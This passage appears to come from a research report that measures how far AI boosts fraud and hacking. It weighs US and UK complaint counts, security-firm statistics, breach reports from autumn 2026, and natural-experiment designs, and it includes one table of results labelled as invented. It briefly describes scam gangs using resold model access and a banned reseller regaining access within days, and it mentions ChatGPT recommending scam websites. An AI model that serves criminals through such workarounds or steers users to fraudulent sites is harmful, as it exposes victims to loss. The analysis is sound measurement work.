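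Victims also can't report AI use they don't notice. Only 803 of the 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing (0.4%) mention AI, although about half of all spam was AI-written by April 2025. Spam and phishing aren't the same thing, but the gap is so wide that the complaint data must miss a lot of AI-written text.

The average AI-related complaint involves a loss of about $39,900, compared with $20,700 for all complaints. Much of this difference arises because investment fraud, the costliest type of crime by total losses, makes up 19% of AI-related complaints and 7% of the rest. The difference is proportionally smaller within investment fraud, where the average loss is $145,000 when the complaint mentions AI and $118,500 overall. In romance fraud, the average loss is lower when the complaint mentions AI, at $30,400 compared with $40,100 overall. If AI made scams much more persuasive,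 average losses should be higher in both types of fraud. The FBI argues that the gap between AI-related and total investment losses shows that many victims don't realise AI was involved. Some surely don't, but scams that used no AI would produce the same gap.

In the UK, the number of reports naming AI rose much faster. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the London security think tank RUSI, quotes a 370% increase from the annual assessment of Report Fraud, the national reporting service. A press release from the City of London Police, who run the service, gives counts of 193 for the 2024–25 financial year and 956 for 2025–26, a rise of 395%. A starting count of about 203 would give 370%, so the two figures may come from slightly different versions of the data.

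The number of reports naming AI is the number of frauds reported, multiplied by the share that used AI and by the share of those in which the victim noticed and mentioned it. Reports naming AI grew about fivefold. City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* puts the rise in investment fraud reports, the largest group among those naming AI, at 31%. That leaves a factor of about 3.8 for the two shares combined, and the counts don't show how much each contributed. Celebrity deepfakes have been in the news, so victims may have become quicker to suspect AI. Report Fraud also replaced the Action Fraud service in December 2025, partway through the second year, and a new reporting form can change what people mention. FStech's *Romance fraud victims lost over £102m last year* reports that police partly attribute a 29% rise in romance fraud reports to greater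 awareness and confidence.

Even if all 956 AI reports concerned investment fraud, they would be under 3% of the 34,673 investment fraud reports in 2025, and their £9.6 million in losses would be about 1% of the £879.8 million lost. The 763 additional AI reports could account for at most about 9% of the growth in investment fraud reports. Fraud that companies record, which doesn't depend on victims coming forward, grew much more slowly. FinTech Global's *UK fraud hits record high as AI accelerates crime* reports 444,000 cases in the database of Cifas, a fraud prevention service, up 6% in 2025. But most of those cases involve stolen identities or accounts, so they could miss growth in conversational scams.

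RUSI reports that in June 2026 a scam-checking service found ChatGPT recommending copycat websites of a closed shoe retailer to people looking for the retailer. Victims of those sites could accurately report that AI was involved, even though the scammers may not have used it, which complicates any count of this kind.

### Percentages from security firms

Security companies publish much larger increases. *Send to which account?* cites a 1,265% rise in malicious phishing emails from a 2023 SlashNext report, and press coverage linked the rise to ChatGPT. Such a figure counts the emails one company's products caught, so it depends on how many inboxes they protect and how well they detect phishing. A 1,265% rise means 13.65 times as many emails. If, hypothetically, SlashNext had doubled its number of customers and tripled the share of phishing it caught, the average customer would have received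 only about 2.3 times as many.

The useful figure would be phishing emails per thousand inboxes, measured with the same detection method in both periods. Alvaro (2026), in *Cyber fraud attacks up 17%, new findings reveal*, reports a much smaller increase from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which also sells fraud detection. The two numbers cover different years and different events, so they don't contradict each other, but people could choose between them to alarm or reassure readers. Some other percentages measure opinion, such as Experian's finding, which Apetrei reports, that 53% of businesses named AI-generated phishing as a leading AI-related fraud concern.

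### The attacks of autumn 2026

The sharpest recent increase is in break-ins. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open-weight models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, which is in effect a claim of cost uplift. But "a marked rise" doesn't quantify the increase, and the agency's investigators had to judge which attackers were using AI.

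Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). At that pace October would bring about 1,600 reports, at least eight times the spring level. The figure covers all such breaches, not only those that mention AI, so the increase can't be explained by more breaches being labelled as AI-related.

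Other causes remain possible. One break-in at a software supplier could lead many of its customers to file reports, and publicity could make companies check their systems and discover older breaches. It would help to compare the rise with reports of lost laptops and misdirected emails, which should also rise if companies have merely become more willing to report. It would also help to count the separate intrusions behind the 830 reports. If that count also rose eightfold and the attackers' tools turned out to be mostly agents, this would be stronger evidence of uplift than any of the fraud figures. It would be evidence mainly about account abuse and data theft, which supply scammers with logins and personal details, and much less about scam conversations.

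The next table sets out the different kinds of data together.

| Field data | What uplift would do | What else could do the same | What it shows now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and job adverts | Lower pay and fewer jobs for typists, steady or higher prices for receiving accounts and video work | More trafficked workers, currency changes, bank crackdowns | Single prices, no trend |
| AI share of messages | More replies or payments from AI-written messages than from the same senders' other messages | Changes in human writing, better detection | Wide adoption: about half of spam |
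| Personalised share of phishing | A steady rise | Better data on victims from leaks | 8.6% of real spear phishing in one sample |
| Developers' reports | More conversation and more takings per operator | More investigators, choice of notable cases | Large AI-run operations exist, takings unknown |
| Decoys | Scammers spend longer on poor targets | A shortage of richer targets | Records of human scammers, not yet a comparison |
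| Total reported losses | Faster growth, with more small losses | More reporting, new data sources, cryptocurrency | Up about 25% in the US, no faster than before |
| Complaints naming AI | A rise even with awareness held constant | Publicity, new forms, AI on the victim's side | Up fivefold in the UK from a very small base |
| Breach reports | More separate intrusions, by more attackers | One supplier's breach, late discovery | At least eightfold in Japan, cause uncertain |

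### Natural experiments

In a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control, such as a model release, a ban or a price change, affects one group and leaves a similar group alone. The researcher measures both groups before and after the event. The effect is the change in the first group minus the change in the second:

effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

The second group shows what would have happened anyway. This works only if the two groups were moving in parallel before the event.

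Model releases are hard to use as natural experiments because criminals everywhere get the new model at about the same time. The spam study has a clear before and after, but no comparison group of spammers who couldn't use ChatGPT. One way around this is to compare crimes that agents should help with a lot to crimes they should help with less. The FBI's three-year counts for people aged 60 or over allow a rough version of this comparison. In the table, the first group covers romance, investment, tech support and government impersonation scams, which all require conversation. The second covers card and cheque fraud, identity theft, personal data breaches and SIM swaps (taking over someone's phone number).

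| Complaints from people aged 60 or over | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation-heavy scams | 34,396 | 38,372 | 57,076 | 12% | 49% |
| Other types | 13,699 | 17,322 | 22,486 | 26% | 30% |

In 2025 conversation-heavy scams grew 19 percentage points faster than the comparison group, which is consistent with agents handling the conversations. The gap can't be credited to AI, though, because these scams had grown 15 points more slowly a year earlier, so the two groups weren't moving in parallel. Investment fraud accounted for 40% of the extra conversation-heavy complaints, and a few large gangs could have caused that. The calculation also leaves out phishing, where complaints from this age group rose from 2,856 to 48,064 in two years. That jump is so large that a change in how people reported these complaints or how the FBI classified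 them may explain part of it.

Bans and new laws are more promising because they affect some criminals and not others. Twitter's mass suspension of the fake accounts that Thomas and colleagues had traced was a before-and-after test of access cost, but it had no comparison group. The UK's 2025 law against SIM farms could provide a better test. Researchers could compare the daily price of British phone verifications with prices in similar countries without such a law, then check whether scams from British numbers fell.

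The best opportunity to measure AI's own effect may come when a developer shuts down a reseller that supplies scammers with its models. The dating-app network used such resellers. A messaging platform that knew which groups of scam accounts had depended on the reseller could compare them with groups of similar size that bought access elsewhere. The next table gives invented results for this comparison.

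| Scam groups | New targets, week before | New targets, week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost their supplier | 100,000 | 57,000 | −43% |
| Bought access elsewhere | 80,000 | 76,000 | −5% |

Without the closure, the first group would probably also have lost about 5%, leaving 95,000 targets. It reached 57,000, or 40% fewer, so access to that model accounted for about 38,000 targets that week. This is uplift in the strict sense, because the gangs fell back on the best alternative they could find, whether that was another model, translation software or more typists. If most of them switched to another model, the figure would understate the uplift from AI as a whole.

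The comparison has to be daily because scammers recover fast. In an unrelated case, Anthropic found that a banned reselling platform had regained access within days. Gangs that lose their supplier may also crowd into the other resellers and slow them down, which would change the comparison group. Developers tend to notice a reseller when its customers are unusually busy, and such groups often become less active anyway, so the platform would also need to match groups on several months of activity.

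Banks could supply the last measurement, the amount of money reaching each group's receiving accounts. If payments also fell by about 40%, the model had been increasing the gangs' income. If payments barely changed, either the lost conversations were with people who would never have paid, or the gangs were already collecting as much as their accounts could take.
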